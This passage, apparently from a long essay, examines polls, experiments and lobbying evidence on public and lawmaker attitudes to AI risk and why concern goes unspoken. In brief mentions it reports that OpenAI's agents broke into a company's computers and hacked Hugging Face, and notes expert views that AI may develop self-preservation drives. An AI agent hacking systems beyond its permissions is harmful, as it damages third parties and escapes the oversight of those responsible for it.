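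Evidence is mixed on whether electoral safety encourages prevention. In *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, Karagul used Turkey's 2023 earthquake to compare places on either side of municipal boundaries, and argues that political competition weakened the incentive to enforce disaster-preparedness rules. This fits Jacobs's account. But in the Canadian bridge experiment described earlier, the closeness of the next election made no detectable difference.

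For AI, the third condition may be the hardest to meet, because the costs would fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists. The second is also uncertain, because lawmakers who think testing would achieve little have no reason to risk anything for it.

### Judging extinction

Voters may also misjudge how bad the worst outcome would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States across several studies. The question compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

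Almost anyone would rank no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dead as worse, and everyone dead as worst. But Schubert and colleagues also asked whether the difference is greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Parfit, whose own version used 99%, thought the second difference was much greater because extinction rules out all future generations. Without further prompting, only about a quarter of participants agreed. Most thought the first difference was greater.

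More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when humanity died out through sterilization instead of mass death, or when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. When participants read that survivors would go on to build a far better world, about three-quarters said extinction was uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues infer that people usually focus on immediate deaths and suffering, and think little about the generations that would never exist.

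This resembles scope neglect but isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone can count every victim correctly and still believe that a person who is never born loses nothing. Philosophers disagree about that belief. The prompt about a far better world also gave participants new facts as well as a reminder.

The difference in values affects some policy choices more than others. Suppose a government can afford to remove either a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 80% of people or a 0.7% chance of extinction. Removing the first risk prevents more expected deaths among people alive today (0.8% of humanity against 0.7%), but removing the second is far more valuable if future generations count too. Neither view justifies ignoring both dangers, and participants in the study did think humanity should prevent extinction, so a voter can disagree with Parfit and still want dangerous AI models tested.

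### From floods and pensions to AI

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because disasters are common. In 95% of their observations, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more of damage in the county during the three years before the election. There is no such record of AI catastrophes. Nobody can compare thousands of counties that had AI testing with thousands that did not, so an equivalent of the $15 can't be calculated. The 2026 midterms are only one election, so their results can't provide that estimate.

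Hartmann's result is also hard to apply to AI policy. A politician in Malawi can point to a village that stayed dry while the next one flooded, but a law that stops people from losing control of an AI system offers no such comparison. The law could still produce visible successes, such as the discovery in testing that a model gave useful advice on biological weapons. Voters might reward those, although developers would probably dispute how dangerous the model had been.

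In other ways, AI rules might win voters' support more easily than flood defenses. The governor in the American survey raised taxes, whereas developers would pay for most AI testing. Relief also competes less directly with prevention, because a president could send checks after a hurricane, or after an AI-assisted cyberattack closed hospitals for a week, but not after human extinction. The evidence from floods therefore applies better to AI harms that people could recover from.

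Those smaller harms could serve as warning shots, visible but survivable incidents that prompt governments to act. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had already been warning about California's levees before Katrina. Yet the urgency can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and other flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in response to a somewhat different question, only 2% of the city's voters called them the top concern. After an earlier hurricane, in 1965, the federal government had expanded its work on New Orleans's levees and planned to finish by 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck. After an AI accident, governments might likewise pass a law but fail to keep funding the inspectors.

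## Opinion surveys: what the public believes about AI

Most US voters think AI could cause a disaster. This matters for policy because voters are unlikely to reward a politician for preventing a disaster they think can't happen. In a poll that ended on October 5, 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Some 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

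In May 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release, 61% of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The October 2026 figure was also roughly the same as in August 2025, when 67% of 4,446 adults surveyed expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

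These numbers hardly changed over three years of rapid progress in AI, but a question about what "could" happen can miss large increases in concern. Someone whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 20% would have said yes both times. Questions about degree are more informative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned.

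Most Americans also want AI to be regulated. In a mid-May Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

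The Program for Public Consultation (2026), a research group at the University of Maryland, asked about specific proposals. In February, 80% of 2,509 adults favored a new federal agency to monitor AI programs, anticipate problems and enforce regulation. The group repeated the question in May and June in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, and at least 75% of respondents in each favored the agency.

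### How wording changes the answer

The Maryland researchers also asked about working with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs", which 77% of adults favored, including 78% of Republicans. Three months later, Fox News found voters almost evenly split, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanting it to act independently. Six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

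The two polls sampled different groups, but the wording probably matters more. The Maryland researchers proposed a treaty and asked for a verdict, while Fox News offered an alternative. Some people agree to almost anything a pollster proposes, which inflates support in the first kind of question. Suppose 51% of people really want to coordinate, and a share *a* of the rest endorse a treaty only because someone proposed it. Then

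0.51 + 0.49 × *a* = 0.77,

so *a* is about 0.53. More than half of those who would rather act alone would have to be that agreeable, which seems too many. More likely, a good number of people would accept a treaty but would prefer the United States to keep its freedom of action. For a senator wondering how a treaty would fare in a real campaign, the Fox News result is probably the better guide, since opponents would make sure voters heard the alternative.

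People's tendency to agree with pollsters' statements can't explain the worry about AI in general, because the worry persists when pollsters offer both sides. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the country, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a November online poll of 1,800 Russians, 59% said fears of AI escaping human control were justified and 31% said they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

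Broad questions about whether AI is good or bad produce much less consistent results. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, compares two seemingly contradictory surveys from 2025, one by Ipsos and one by the Pew Research Center. Second Raven also repeated the Ipsos question with 500 adults. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, described by The Washington Times (2026), produced results that differ from both.

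| Poll | What it asked | Favorable to AI | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | Whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% |
| Second Raven, October 2025 | The same | 50% | 20% |
| Pew, 2025 | Whether people feel excited or concerned | 10% | 50% |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs | 34% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether AI will do more good or harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 53% |
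| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether AI's impact on society is positive or negative | 11% | 39% |

Views of AI were most favorable in the polls that asked about "products and services". That wording brings to mind things people chose to use, and it is also a favorable statement, which people inclined to agree with survey statements will tend to endorse. In the last poll, half the respondents were unsure or didn't answer, so the result could be reported either as overwhelming opposition to AI or as evidence that the public hasn't made up its mind.

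Second Raven used an AI interviewer to ask its 500 respondents what they had been picturing when they thought about AI. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Only 36% had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs. In that group, 31% said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 39% disagreed. Among people who had thought only about their own lives, 62% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed.

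Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. But respondents chose what to think about, so the causation could also run the other way, as people who already dislike AI may be quicker to bring up society. Asking a random half of respondents to consider society would settle whether what they have in mind affects their answers. The two groups don't necessarily disagree, since a chatbot can be useful to the person using it and also bad for the job market.

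Annenberg's data suggest that people have real opinions about AI and don't just make up an answer when a pollster calls. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's future impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions were about as stable as their accounts of their own behavior.

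### Use or development

Quinnipiac's poll partly supports Koonin's claim that Americans are unhappy about the use of AI rather than its development. In the poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

But a third of the public is a lot of people, and the first answer also covers someone using AI to make a biological weapon, which AI safety policy is meant to prevent. When Quinnipiac asked about development, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Given four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but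 not stop it. Koonin may be right about what annoys people most, but many people also support rules on development.

None of these questions included a downside for respondents themselves. Someone who isn't waiting for a new drug can easily accept a policy "even if it slows down AI development." Support might be lower if the questions included a personal downside.

### Important, but not most important

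Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. In the November 2026 midterms, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. Respondents to an earlier survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

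Yet when another poll asked about the need for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan to regulate AI and protect jobs, 81% of voters called this essential or important, according to Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. Both results can be true, because people can call any number of issues important but can rank only one first. This poll's question also combines AI regulation with job protection, so someone who cares about jobs but has never thought about AI safety would call such a plan important.

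Voting on the price of groceries doesn't show that a person's fear of human extinction from AI is shallow. An issue can decide a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates on it, and few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, though not the most crucial issue. Sherrod Brown, who made data centers a central part of his campaign, won a Senate seat in Ohio. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in early summer. Over the same months, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance.

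A data center is noisy and may raise the neighbors' electricity bills, but most people will never notice that a company skipped a safety test. Politicians who respond to anger about data centers won't necessarily produce AI safety policy, since they could satisfy many of the angry voters by having the data center built in another county.

### Choosing between whole policies

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment that makes people weigh several things at once. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

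- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- The rules came from either governments or technology firms.
- They applied at either the national or the international level.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could tell how much each one affected people's choices. Purpose mattered most, with people choosing safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. On average, people also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were about a quarter as large.

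The 12 points somewhat understate the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose could not affect the choice. After a rough correction for this, people appear to have picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time when only one of the two aimed at safety. That is still a much smaller majority than in the Fox News poll, where respondents put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. Some of the difference must come from people clicking carelessly through nine pairs, but the preference for safety also seems weaker when other considerations compete with it.

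The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. Coordinated limits on AI would most need the participation of these two countries. The results don't show that people in either country oppose international rules, however, and the American result fits the even split that Fox News found.

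Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about losing control of superintelligence, so their results apply to AI safety policy only by analogy. Respondents preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare, where people may worry most about machines acting on their own, than for AI in the workplace or policing.

### What counts as a mistake

Showing that the public misperceives the risk of AI catastrophe requires knowing how large that risk is, and experts disagree about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at practically zero. In a larger survey that Field describes, roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A member of the public who says AI "could" endanger humanity is well within the range of expert opinion.

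Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both.

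The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would be a good place to start. That might help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the concern could just as easily have come first. With a 10% response rate, the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views. The answers predate the AI advances of 2026, so the 42% who thought AI that outdoes the best scientists was "too far away to be worth worrying about" might not say so today.

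Factual errors are easier to identify. For example, it is wrong to think that AI agents have never broken into a company's computers, because OpenAI's agents did so in the summer of 2026. It is also wrong to think that federal law requires developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The first mistake would make people too complacent about the technology and the second too confident in the government, and a good briefing could correct both. Pollsters have often asked Americans how they feel about AI, but much less often what they know about it.

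Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, to which the answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right supported AI regulation more than others with similar education, income and politics. This is modest evidence that people don't want rules out of ignorance. But the quiz mostly tests whether someone follows the news, and a person could pass it with badly outdated ideas of what AI can do.

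Second Raven cites figures from Stanford's AI Index in which 73% of experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to have a positive impact on jobs. This gap doesn't prove the public wrong, because knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an authority on the labor market, and many AI experts earn their living from the technology's success.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much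 more throughout. Distraction could still be a problem in Congress, where time spent on one bill leaves less for others.

### Is the public irrational?

American polls are strong evidence that the public is not complacent about AI. In an AP poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is President Trump's usual reason for not slowing down. On this evidence, the public is more cautious than the administration and closer to the company heads who have called for a slowdown.

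Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey contains hints of a similar gap. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety ahead of innovation, although they more strongly favored government control over company control. Most of these people aren't politicians, and nobody seems to have put the same questions to members of Congress and their constituents. The local officials surveyed in 2023 supported AI regulation about as much as the public does.

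Americans expect AI to do good in some areas and harm in others, which suggests that they don't simply dread it. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad, while for privacy the figures were 6% and 69%. People who used AI often were evenly divided about its impact on the country, but 63% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The public might still be too frightened. A truck driver who told AP about his fears brought up *The Terminator*, which is poor evidence about AI even if his fears turn out to be justified.

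Polls can't show whether people have thought carefully about AI. A wrong answer to a pollster has no consequences for the person who gives it, so respondents may be as careless as Caplan says voters are. Polls do make some excuses for inaction less convincing. If Marsh votes against AI testing because she thinks her constituents aren't worried, she has probably misread them, though she may well be right if her reason is that they will vote on the cost of living anyway.

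## Studies of silence: misjudged opinion and the cost of speaking out

Ellen Marsh may misjudge her colleagues' opinions as badly as her constituents'. Her belief about their views on AI is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. When most members of a group make the same mistake about the group's opinion, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. The psychologist Dale Miller gives an early example in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). In a survey published in 1931, most white members of American college fraternities said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they thought most other members did, and they consistently voted against admitting them.

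### How a majority goes quiet

Suppose 60 of 100 legislators privately fear an AI catastrophe. Most of them are afraid of ridicule, so only 6 mention it at work. The 40 who aren't worried risk nothing by calling it science fiction, and 20 of them do. Anyone who takes this talk as a fair sample concludes that 23% of the legislature is worried (6 of 26). The worried members draw the same conclusion. If 3 of the 6 then decide they are on the losing side and stop talking, the apparent share falls to 13% (3 of 23), even though 60 members are still worried.

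This can happen even without loud opponents. Miller describes students who are confused by a lecture but don't ask questions for fear of looking stupid. Each sees no other hands up and assumes everyone else understands.

The silence can also break suddenly. Suppose one of the 60 worried legislators will speak up regardless, a second will do so once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. The first speech then sets off all the others. But if the second legislator needs two colleagues to go first, only the first speaks. Two legislatures with almost identical private opinions can therefore look very different in public.

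Other people keep quiet because they correctly judge that they would lose a job or miss a promotion if they spoke out. They may even state in public a view that differs from their private one because of social pressure, which is called preference falsification. Learning what others think helps people who have misjudged their group, but it does little for someone whose boss would fire them for speaking out.

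### Climate policy, the best-measured case

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to guess how many other Americans held certain views on climate. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

| View | Actual share | Average guess |
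|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low, depending on the question. People tend to assume that others agree with them, which probably explains why very conservative respondents were further off than very liberal ones (33 points against 22). But it can't explain why liberals also guessed too low. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were 27 points off on average, and people who hadn't finished high school were 28.

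People who don't know the answer often guess 50%, which would be 17 points too low for the carbon tax. But this habit alone can't explain the results, because the average guess on every question was below 50% and less accurate than 50% would have been.

Some of the gap may come from the polls. Sparkman and colleagues argue that if a flattering description raised support for a policy, it should have raised people's guesses about support too. That argument holds only if people were guessing how others would answer a pollster. If they were estimating how many would back a carbon tax in a real campaign, their lower guesses may have been partly reasonable. Support for an AI treaty was also much lower when a pollster offered an alternative.

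Sparkman and colleagues suggest that these misperceptions may help explain why the United States had no major national climate policy, but they did not test this. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law until then, in the month the study appeared. The law relied mostly on subsidies and did not tax carbon emissions, so misjudged opinion may still have affected what kind of law Congress was willing to pass.

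### Telling people the true figure

If people keep quiet because they underestimate how many others agree with them, telling them the true figure should make them speak up. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested this with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 points in Brazil. Telling them the true figure was "largely ineffective". The one possible exception, which could be due to chance, was that their willingness to express their own pro-climate opinion rose by 0.05 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average informed person would be more willing to speak than 52% of uninformed people, compared with 50% if the information had no effect.

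The second part of the study used existing surveys from 55 countries. People underestimated others' willingness to pay for climate action slightly more in "loose" cultures, which tolerate departures from social norms, than in "tight" ones. One might have expected the opposite, since people in tight cultures have more reason to hide their opinions.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) note in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* that other attempts to correct such mistakes have had mixed results, and that corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large. Misperceptions are often large. Worldwide, 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people think only 43% would. The American gaps that Sparkman and colleagues found are also larger than any in the 11-country study, so corrections might have more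 effect in the United States.

This is a reason to doubt that a frightened but silent Marsh would speak up if she saw a poll of her colleagues. She might respond more strongly to a list of names, because she would know who would support her. She also couldn't tell from a percentage whether those colleagues would speak first.

### Why politicians misjudge voters

*Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira, 2021) used six surveys of Swedish members of parliament between 1985 and 2006, each answered by at least 94% of members. When asked whether most of their own party's voters supported various policies, members were right 73% of the time across 24 issues.

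One reason for their mistakes was unequal contact. When a party's white-collar voters disagreed with the majority of its voters, its members of parliament were 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority view. Disagreement by blue-collar voters had no such effect. White-collar disagreement lowered accuracy by about 18 points among members who never dealt with blue-collar unions and by about 12 points among those who dealt with them once or twice a month. That difference was only just statistically significant.

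Members of parliament also projected their own views onto voters. They judged the opinion of their party's voters correctly about 90% of the time when they shared it and 52% of the time when they didn't, which is little better than chance. Some may instead have adopted whatever view they thought was popular, but Pereira considers this less likely, since politicians usually have settled opinions on policy.

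Pereira then tried to correct such errors. Two weeks before two Swiss referendums in November 2018, 2,917 local officials predicted how their own municipalities would vote. One proposal would have placed the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have subsidized farmers who let their animals keep their horns. The predictions were compared with the actual results, which avoids relying on polls that overstate support. Officials correctly predicted the majority 72% of the time.

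Before predicting, one randomly chosen group of officials guessed the make-up of the local electorate and then saw the true figures. These officials were 6.4 points more accurate on the treaty proposal than officials who got no help. On the horns proposal they were about 3 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group got the same information plus a warning that people overestimate how many others agree with them. The warning made these officials project their own views onto others less, but it did not make their predictions more accurate.

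### From climate to AI

The argument that people also underestimate support for AI rules is an inference from these studies of other subjects, but there are reasons to find it plausible. Sparkman and colleagues point out that perceptions of public opinion tend to lag when opinion has changed recently but laws have not, which fits AI in the United States. An official who hears mostly from AI companies, or from the affluent professionals who put less weight on safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, could also easily conclude that few voters want strict rules.

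But legislators might also overestimate how frightened voters are, because fear of AI gets a great deal of publicity and the most famous people in the industry talk about extinction.

Researchers could test whether members of Congress misjudge public opinion by asking them what share of their constituents want a federal AI agency. The Program for Public Consultation has already asked voters in 28 competitive House districts that question, so researchers could easily compare the members' guesses with the voters' answers. Asking the same members whether they support the agency themselves, and how many of their colleagues they think support it, would show whether they misjudge each other too.

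### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has accidentally produced some evidence about lawmakers' beliefs about what other people believe. It asks British lawmakers to sign a short statement saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems are a threat to national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

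When ControlAI showed the statement to several staffers and members of Parliament (MPs), they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But one in three of the lawmakers briefed signed it, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser who gave the briefings. The statement had 125 signatures by May 5, 2026, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Among politicians who did not already support the cause when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed.

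The people who made the prediction worked in Parliament, yet they misjudged what their colleagues would sign. This mistake could have happened because worried lawmakers were hiding their concern from each other, or because a few cautious advisers guessed badly.

Most of the lawmakers probably weren't hiding their views before the briefing. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for basic tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and a lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. For people like these, the briefing seems to have corrected mistaken beliefs about AI more than mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues thought. ControlAI could have distinguished these effects by asking lawmakers beforehand what they thought of the risk and what they expected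 others in Parliament to think.

The numbers also come from the campaign itself. The Effective Altruism Forum assessment is by members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. The assessment discloses this conflict of interest and recommends giving ControlAI more money.

Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation, so one can't assume that half of the rest would sign too. Nor did every signature come from a briefing. If ControlAI had held 160 meetings, each with one politician who didn't yet support it, a 48.5% success rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come from people who signed by email or were already supportive. (The real number of meetings was somewhat above 160, so this is a rough estimate.)

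lgonza and the co-author rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. Yet one of their own comparisons, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had roughly 46 after 16 months. The rest of its signers sat in the House of Lords or in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The EU campaign did have an easier start, because its cause was already popular and well known.

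Signing the statement is also fairly easy for a politician, because much of it reports what experts have said or repeats a promise the government had already made. An amendment in March 2026 was a harder test of support. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it.

Some American lawmakers are already willing to speak out about AI risk. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But they had already won votes on AI safety, so they had less reason than most lawmakers to fear ridicule.

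### Pressure inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies know more about the technology than legislators do, and may have more to lose by speaking publicly about it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that, soon afterwards, former employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety.

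Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can take large risks with AI without breaking any law. California now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers even when no violation has occurred. For employees who keep quiet to protect their savings, this may help more than any survey of their colleagues' opinions, because they aren't silent as a result of misjudging what their colleagues think.

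In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He also described preference falsification, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

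Nobody outside those conversations can check this, and some of the most senior people express alarm in public too. Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance of disaster is hard to read as a softened view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the next day that he was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A senior Anthropic employee seems able to say alarming things under his own name, but a junior engineer at another company might not feel as free.

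Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but had concluded that no company could develop AI of this kind responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. This was his main complaint, rather than silence. Stanciuc similarly summarizes his argument as being that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. People can be completely open about their fears and still face that competitive pressure.

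### Making private worry public

Openness could help if rival developers would rather slow down together. In the stag hunt version of the race, a developer should slow down only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. If each underestimates how worried the other is, both may race even though both would have preferred to slow down.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of leading AI companies, partly addresses this problem. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list from July 28, the day of publication, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). The total later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

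Several signers wanted to create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that people at the various companies, and in China and the United States, can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post written the day after the letter, thezvi, a close observer, treats it as strong evidence that support was greater than thezvi had thought.

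Signing the letter was fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Amodei signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been shaken when the company's own agents hacked Hugging Face. He also said the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24%, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared for their careers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or signed before they knew where their employer stood.

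AI workers have also signed letters their employers might have disliked. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Signing such a letter is better evidence that employees are willing to speak out than signing one that company leaders supported.

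About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI division, according to a rough estimate that thezvi relays. The figures don't show how many of the others disagreed, were afraid to sign or hadn't heard of it yet.

The signatures are also a poor measure of how frightened the signers are. thezvi praises the drafters for not spelling out the full threat, because this allowed more people to sign. Nate Soares, who wants a much stronger response, accused them of playing down the danger. In comments beside the signatures, one Anthropic employee called the industry's current course "insane and suicidal", while another did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,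 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Pressure to sound alarmed

Social pressure can also make people exaggerate their fears or hide their doubts. Miller describes a 1972 study at Vassar, a liberal American college, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they were. The most liberal students and teachers were the most outspoken. Anthropic presents itself as taking safety seriously, and its leaders talk openly about catastrophe. An engineer there who thinks the danger is overblown might keep quiet and wrongly assume that everyone else is terrified.

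Anthropic's high share of signers could reflect this kind of pressure. A simpler explanation is that people who worry about AI are more likely to take a job there.

Some British lawmakers told García Martínez they suspect that company heads are hyping AI to attract investors. García Martínez answers that scientists with no financial stake give the same warnings, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good reply to the charge of greed, but it doesn't rule out conformity, because people who give up money for a cause may still have picked up their beliefs from their friends.

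Politicians can feel pressure to sound alarmed too. Most American voters are worried about AI, so a candidate may express fears he doesn't have. García Martínez found British lawmakers always polite and unlikely to call a meeting a waste of time, so a few may have signed mainly to please their visitor.

An anonymous survey of AI company staff could detect pressure to either understate or overstate the risk of catastrophe. It would ask employees how likely they think a catastrophe is, what number they would give if a colleague asked, and what number they think most colleagues would give in private. Employees whose private estimate was higher than the one they would give a colleague would be hiding fear, and those whose private estimate was lower would be hiding doubt. The answers might well differ between Anthropic and Meta.

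## Lobbying and campaign records: who reaches lawmakers

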